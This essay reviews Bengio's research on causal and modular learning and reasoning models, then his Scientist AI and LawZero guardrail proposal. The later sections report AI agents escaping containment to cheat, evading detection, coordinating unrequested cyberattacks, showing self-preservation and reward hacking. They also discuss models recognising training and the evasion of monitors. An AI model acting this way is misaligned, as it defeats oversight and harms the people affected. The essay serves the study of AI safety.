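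1. The method samples graphs according to the current probabilities. It trains a small neural network for each variable to predict that variable from its supposed causes, using data without interventions.
2. A simulator alters the mechanism of one variable without revealing which. The method guesses that it is the variable whose predictions have become worst, then scores a new sample of graphs on how well they predict all the other variables.
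3. The method raises the probability of arrows that appear in the better-scoring graphs.

The score in the second step depends on which mechanisms have stayed the same, and no longer on how quickly a model adapts.

On most of the simulated graphs, which had up to 13 variables, the method recovered every arrow. It made 7 errors on the densest 13-variable graph and 6 on Sachs, a standard 11-variable network of protein signalling, where the best competing method made 17. These figures are for the worst of five runs. The method's accuracy in guessing the target of the intervention fell from 95% on graphs with three variables to 71% on graphs with eight. On networks of 37 and 48 variables, Ke and colleagues supplied part of the graph, and the method found 37 of 40 missing arrows in one and 45 of 50 in the other.

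They also tested generalization to new interventions. On four graphs of three variables each, the causal model predicted the results better than a version in which every variable depended on all the others. For a chain of causes, the causal model gave the data an average log-probability of −0.38, compared with −0.46 for the non-causal version.

The learner could observe every variable, only one mechanism changed at a time, and the simulator undid each change before making the next. Even the data for Sachs came from a simulation. The experiments therefore show that a learner can exploit localized changes when they occur. They don't show how often real data change this way, because the researchers built the changes into the data.

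### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

The causal-graph methods need someone to supply the variables. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) instead built a network from separate modules. They didn't assign a process to each module, but hoped each would come to specialize in one during training. In a video of two balls, for example, the motion of each ball is a separate process, independent of the other except when they collide.

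In an LSTM (long short-term memory network), for years the standard recurrent network, all parts of the state that it carries from step to step can affect one another. Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, or RIMs, divide the state among several modules with their own parameters. At each step:

1. Each module uses attention to compare its own state with the items in the input, to which the designers have added a blank item.
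2. The modules that give the least attention to the blank item win the competition. In a typical setting, four out of six win.
3. The winners read the input and update their states. The other modules keep their states unchanged.
4. The winners can then use attention to read from any of the modules, including inactive ones that may have stored something useful.

Goyal and colleagues trained these networks under one set of conditions and tested them under another:

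| Task | Change after training | RIMs | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat ten digits after a blank gap (error, lower is better) | Gap of 200 steps instead of 50 | 0.00 | 3.56 | 0.54 |
| Recognise a digit from its pixels in sequence | 19 × 19 image instead of 14 × 14 | 73.4% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Recognise a digit from its pixels in sequence | 24 × 24 image instead of 14 × 14 | 38.1% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
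| Imitate a simulated running robot (reward) | Noise in the joints | 3,800 | 2,500 | not tested |

On the robot task, the noise reduced the reward from 5,300 to 3,800 with three of the six modules active, and from 5,500 to 2,700 with all six active. The second drop was about as large as the LSTM's. So on this task the benefit came from activating only some of the modules.

The other results are harder to interpret. On the 19 × 19 images, the 73.4% came from a network with four active modules. With five active, accuracy was 43.1%, worse than the LSTM, and with six it was 56.2%. On the copying task, a version with a single module, and therefore no competition, had an error of only 0.2, so specialization among modules cannot explain why it did so much better than the LSTM.

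Goyal and colleagues also replaced the LSTM in a game-playing agent with RIMs and kept the other settings the same. Of the 41 Atari games in their table of scores, RIMs did better in 35, worse in five and equally well in one. Some differences were very large, with the score rising from 26,320 to 230,324 in *Demon Attack* and falling from 13,000 to 1,800 in *Kangaroo*. Each score is an average of three runs. Removing the competition for input reduced performance substantially, though the agent still beat the LSTM.

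The Atari comparison is weaker evidence about generalization than it appears from the win count, because the agents were trained and scored on the same games. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it is still relevant because an agent's data change as its play improves. In a small transfer experiment, which they call very preliminary, they trained agents on three games and then moved them to twelve others. The earlier training helped RIMs in nine of the twelve and the LSTM in three.

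### Whether modules learn to specialize

A good score does not reveal whether the modules have divided up the work as their designers hoped. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created artificial tasks in which they could check. Each example includes a label *c* that selects one of several rules. In the simplest task, the answer is α*x*₁ + β*x*₂, and each rule has its own values of α and β. A network with as many modules as rules could devote one module to each. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, and compared four designs:

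- a single network without modules
- a modular network that learns to choose modules from the whole input
- a modular network that learns to choose modules from the label *c* alone
- a modular network in which the researchers assign one module to each rule

The network with assigned modules did better than the single network in most comparisons, on both familiar and altered data, and it learned faster. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the single network often did about as well, and sometimes better.

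Ordinary modular networks, which had to learn the division themselves, generally beat the single network, but often only slightly. Training left some modules unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules increased. Basing the choice of modules on the label alone helped but did not solve the problem.

Knowledge divided along the true rules did generalize better, which supports Bengio's case. But ordinary training did not find that division, even when the network had enough modules and the relevant label, which undermines another part of his case. The explanation for the RIMs results is also in some doubt, since a modular network can outperform a single one without specializing properly.

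The study by Mittal and colleagues is limited by its use of fresh data at every training step, because unlimited data makes the benefit of a good assumption harder to detect. Goyal and Bengio call built-in assumptions "training data in disguise" and expect their advantage to shrink on very large datasets. Mittal and colleagues also did not tune the settings for each model. Their altered data had larger input values or longer sequences rather than a change to one rule, so they did not test the localized change hypothesis.

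Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need additional inductive biases, such as a penalty that encourages even use of the modules. Engineers have used such penalties in mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text to a few of many modules. These models show that sparse modular networks can work at large scale, but their designers chose sparse modularity mainly to save computation, and the modules need not correspond to causal mechanisms.

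### Reasoning models and the forecast about scale

Goyal and Bengio forecast that more data and computing power would be "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". The main test of this forecast is now reasoning models, which are language models that learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024.

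Training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The model attempts the same problem, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, several times. Each attempt consists of written working and a final answer, and a program checks the answer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

In one common version, the training signal for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The average is 0.25, so training reinforces everything written in the two correct attempts with a weight of 0.75 and discourages everything in the other six with a weight of 0.25, without anyone having to mark the individual steps. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to produce working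 that leads to correct answers, which can include checking a result or abandoning a failed approach.

This resembles Bengio's description of System 2 in that the computation is slow and sequential, takes place largely in words, and proceeds in steps that can build on earlier ones. The reward also determines which intermediate thoughts are useful, much as Bengio had proposed in 2017 for training attention. But the method does not require a workspace with a few slots or an explicit causal graph. DeepSeek's R1 (2025), whose developers published their training method, is a transformer that can draw on all the text it has written so far. It does have modules, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, but they were already part of the language model before the reasoning training began.

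AI systems have quickly become better at handling new situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by placing a system in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to find out how things work by acting. This is close to the agent's perspective that Bengio said was missing in 2019. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

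Bengio was right that deliberate, sequential reasoning would matter, but his group's expectation that it would need new structure built into the network has held up much less well. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a network can learn useful step-by-step reasoning without the specialised designs that Bengio's group had been testing. The strongest systems may still have structural features that outsiders do not know about, because companies disclose less about their leading models than DeepSeek did about R1.

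Goyal and Bengio count training methods as inductive biases, as well as network designs. By that definition, reinforcement learning on written working would be one of the additions they asked for, which would support the forecast. This reading is fair, but it makes the forecast much less informative, because almost any successful change to training would confirm it.

The narrower claim about causal structure is still open. Goyal and Bengio recommended testing a learner's built-in assumptions by giving it only a few examples of a new situation. A score on ARC-AGI-3 does not separate the ability to learn this way from the effects of vast earlier training. A more direct test would change one rule in an environment that a model has already mastered and count the attempts it needs to recover. If the model's knowledge is divided along causal lines, it should recover much faster than after a change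 to many rules, and it should keep what it knew about the rest of the environment.

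## From System 2 research to Scientist AI

Before the first reasoning models appeared, Bengio had begun to apply his System 2 ideas to a different project, an AI that could explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. He developed the proposal in blog posts and papers between 2023 and 2026, and many of its methods come from his earlier research.

### A world model and an inference machine

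Bengio and Hu (2023), in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, divided reasoning between a world model, which holds knowledge of how things work, and an inference machine, which uses that knowledge to answer questions. In Go, the world model is the short list of rules. The inference machine picks the moves, and must be a very large network to play at champion level.

A world model should be compact, because real data is limited and a large network can easily fit chance patterns in it that will not recur. The inference machine can be as large as the computing budget allows, since it can train on an unlimited number of made-up questions and check its answers against the world model. Bengio and Hu thought using one network for both jobs was a weakness of language models.

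They also doubted that a standalone System 2 network would be practical. System 2 might simply organise the work and training of fast networks so that their answers agree with a compact world model. This idea fits Kahneman's view that a model of the world belongs to System 1 better than the keynote's two-column slide did.

To train the inference machine, they proposed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio's lab had developed. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example a molecule atom by atom. Training adjusts its choices until the probability of producing each object is proportional to that object's score. If three candidate explanations score 6, 3 and 1, it should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A method that only maximised the score would produce just the first, even though the other two matter if the first is wrong.

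### The 2023 safety proposal

In May 2023 Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, turned this division into a safety proposal. One network, the "AI Scientist", would generate theories with probabilities close to the Bayesian posterior, *P*(theory | data). He compared it to a physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. A second network would learn from the first to estimate *P*(answer | question, data), which is in principle an average over all the theories:

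*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(theory | data) *P*(answer | question, theory)

Bengio called the second network the "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI because it has no goal and does not plan.

Averaging over theories guards against overconfidence. Suppose one theory has a 95% posterior probability and implies that an action is harmless, while another has a 5% probability and implies a 40% chance of disaster. A network that used only the more likely theory would allow the action. Averaging over both gives a 2% chance of disaster, and Bengio proposed rejecting any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people.

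In February 2025 Bengio and twelve co-authors expanded the proposal into a research plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. According to its abstract, reproduced by LawZero, the paper traces the risks of AI agents to current training methods. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, that June to carry out the plan. In his announcement, quoted in Fortune (2025), he cited evidence of "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation" in leading models. LawZero had US$30 million at its launch, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025).

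### Why Bengio distrusts training by reward

On 11 September 2026, Bengio gave his fullest explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In the months before, AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

He attributes such behaviour to both stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so they reproduce patterns that reflect those goals. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earns a reward, and human raters may reward flattery, or deception they fail to notice. After training, the system behaves as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a better optimiser should pursue them more often even if no one specified them. Bengio therefore expects the misbehaviour to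 become more severe as capabilities grow, though he presents this account as a set of hypotheses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the related argument that breaking a safety rule can earn more expected reward than following it if a monitor misses enough violations.

### System 1 and System 2 in the 2026 design

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove both sources of unwanted goals. Their central component, the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. They call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the prior assumptions, the data and the kinds of theory allowed, and not on the consequences of giving it.

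The Predictor can answer a question in a direct pass through the network or with help from a second network called the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct pass to System 1, because it is fast but "potentially incoherent" and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. In the System 2 version, the Explainer proposes a small set of statements that bear on the question, the Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system averages over the possibilities.

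Suppose the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a proof sketch *z*. The Predictor gives *z* a probability of 0.8 of being correct. It gives the conjecture a probability of 0.95 if *z* is correct and 0.3 if it is not. The System 2 answer is then:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82

If the direct answer was 0.6, the two are inconsistent, and the training objective penalises such inconsistencies. The system can also show the user the proof sketch as an explanation.

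Of the two components, the Explainer more closely resembles the AI Scientist described in the 2023 post. The Predictor does much of the job of that post's "AI Agent", although it returns only the probability of a statement. The safety argument now has to cover a component of the kind Bengio had considered riskier.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models are already consistent in this way without the special training. Potash asked each model for the probability directly and, in separate calls, for the numbers that go into the sum. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two results differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, even when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency. In every model, larger inconsistencies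 were associated with larger errors, so the check can flag unreliable answers even when nobody knows the right one.

These results make consistency look attainable, but they also suggest that coming close on short questions doesn't require a new kind of AI. Consistency also doesn't guarantee honesty, since false probabilities can be perfectly consistent with each other.

### Separating claims from facts

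A network that learns to continue human text also learns to reproduce the mistakes, lies and expressions of desire in it. The design therefore includes a step called contextualization, which sorts every record into two kinds before training. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act" with a source and a date. For example, contextualization would replace the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward with the true statement that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025.

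The Predictor still has to estimate whether the claim itself is true. Whenever the data records that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. If a drug works, that fact helps explain trial results, textbook entries and doctors' advice, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour such factual explanations because they are more compact.

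This assumption could fail. In the Predictor, "X is true" might come to function as "reputable sources say X", which would fit most of the data nearly as well but lead the Predictor to repeat those sources' errors. Bengio and colleagues propose to look for this by asking about the same claim in both forms and by checking whether the answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated.

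They specify contextualization only as a list of requirements and have not published an algorithm for it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making an AI honest "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". However, relabelling an internet-scale dataset is a large undertaking, and any claim wrongly labelled as fact would enter training as known to be true.

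### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates another danger with a footballer who has to predict the result of a World Cup match he is playing in. He can make sure he is right by predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly. A network rewarded when its published forecasts come true could develop a similar strategy.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. Developers fix the dataset in advance, and they never reward, penalise or select a Predictor, or any saved version of it, because of what happens after someone uses its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, just as it forecasts other events. People can later add the effects they observe to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records.

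Some forecasts influence the events they are about. For example, depositors might leave their money in a bank if the published chance of its failure is 5%, but rush to withdraw it if the figure is 90%, and the bank might then fail with exactly the published probability. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. In the 2026 design, the program code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, must choose using explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also locates the problem in the Scaffold and proposes its own treatment of such cases. Choosing a forecast this way still influences what happens, but people can inspect the rule used to choose it.

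### The guardrail

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by at least a threshold α.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. Log-odds also capture changes in very rare events, since doubling any small risk, even from one in a million to two in a million, adds about 0.69.

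The guardrail can also screen the actions of other companies' AI agents, which is the first job LawZero has planned for it.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its deployment, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of the designated harm by more than a set limit compared with releasing nothing. They prove that at every step of training:

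P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors refer to bands of Predictors with about the same training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead one billion, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

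Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal about consequences and could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

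The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on these two expectations. The chatbot calculation is weak support for them, since errors within one network are rarely independent. A single mistaken generalisation, such as treating gradual emotional manipulation as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss, and they require training to include enough questions about harm for such errors to raise that loss substantially.

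Measuring the factors is hard too. R_shell concerns randomly initialised networks that already have a given loss, and at the low losses that matter there are practically none to sample. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute a small estimate of R_shell, but Bengio and colleagues accept that failing to find them could not confirm the estimate. For anyone unconvinced, they offer a simpler argument that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, and is then safe if the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. This argument does not rule out a dangerous Predictor partway through training, and it still assumes that the data contain enough information about the hazards.

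The network might also contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps by stating intermediate steps as sentences whose probabilities contribute to the result, but Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution.

### What Bengio kept and what he reversed

The Explainer's small set of statements plays the role that the conscious state played in the 2017 paper. The Predictor succeeds that paper's verifier, which estimated whether a thought was true. The theories are still causal. The design assumes that the mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past, much as the localized change hypothesis assumes that most mechanisms stay fixed. Uncertainty is now the main output. Natural language supplies the concepts, so the system does not have to discover them from images.

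Bengio reversed his position on agency. In the 2019 keynote he wanted agents that act and seek knowledge, but his 2026 design gives the Predictor no goals and leaves any necessary action to the Scaffold. He also dropped his 2017 idea that an agent's reward should determine which thoughts are useful. Intermediate statements must now help explain a fixed dataset.

### Learning causes without acting

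In 2023, Bengio described a drawback of giving up action. Many causal theories fit even an infinite dataset unless it includes experiments on every causal variable, and some experiments are impossible because "we cannot move the sun around ourselves".

Suppose that patients who take a drug usually recover. The drug may work, or doctors may be giving it to patients who would have recovered anyway. If the records support both theories equally, and the theories predict recovery rates of 80% and 50% for a new patient who takes the drug, the estimate should be 65%, the average of the two. More records of the same kind will not show which theory is right, but a randomised trial could.

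Bengio's answer is that the system can read about experiments people have done, and can keep considering rival theories when the evidence doesn't decide between them. This answer is good for safety but less satisfactory for usefulness, because a guardrail that accounts for every plausible theory of harm may block many harmless actions in poorly understood areas. The Predictor's uncertainty can at least indicate which experiments are worth doing, and people or the Scaffold could then arrange them.

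### Dangerous plans and competition from agents

A simple program could use the Predictor to find plans, although the Predictor does not write them itself. The program would generate thousands of candidate plans, get the Predictor's probability of success for each and keep the best. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. The guardrail should stop plans with foreseeable harms, provided the operator has defined harm adequately and leaves the guardrail switched on. The bound does not cover deliberate misuse, honest errors or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

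Small risks can also accumulate. With α = 0.1, if their effects add up, fifty answers each just below the threshold could raise the log-odds of harm by almost 5, multiplying the odds by nearly 150. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk of each answer does not by itself limit the total risk, and that anyone deploying a real system would have to establish how the two are related.

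A system without goals might also lose out commercially to agents that search, run code and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold can use tools for the Predictor, as long as the results serve only as information for the current question. They rule out training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions, a method that has worked very well for other systems. They argue that contextualized data retain all the information in ordinary text, so the Predictor should in principle be able to predict as well as a language model, but they have not tested this. They also want to train the Predictor from scratch.

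Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids some of this competition, because other companies' agents would carry out the tasks. Scientist AI would still have to recognise harm in the plans of systems that may be more capable than it is. A safe design also does not stop anyone from building an unsafe one, which Bengio regarded in 2023 as a mainly political and legal problem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a direction of the organisation's current research. These will need a safety argument that goes beyond the present bound.

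### Experiments and timetable

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a trained Predictor. LawZero has published some related work on existing models, which bears on the motivation for Scientist AI but does not test the design. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues found in 2026 that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity, and often identified the affected sentence with perfect accuracy. Some of these disturbances resemble techniques used in training, so a model might recognise that it is in training, which would make its behaviour there a poorer guide to its behaviour in use.

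LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its work. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).
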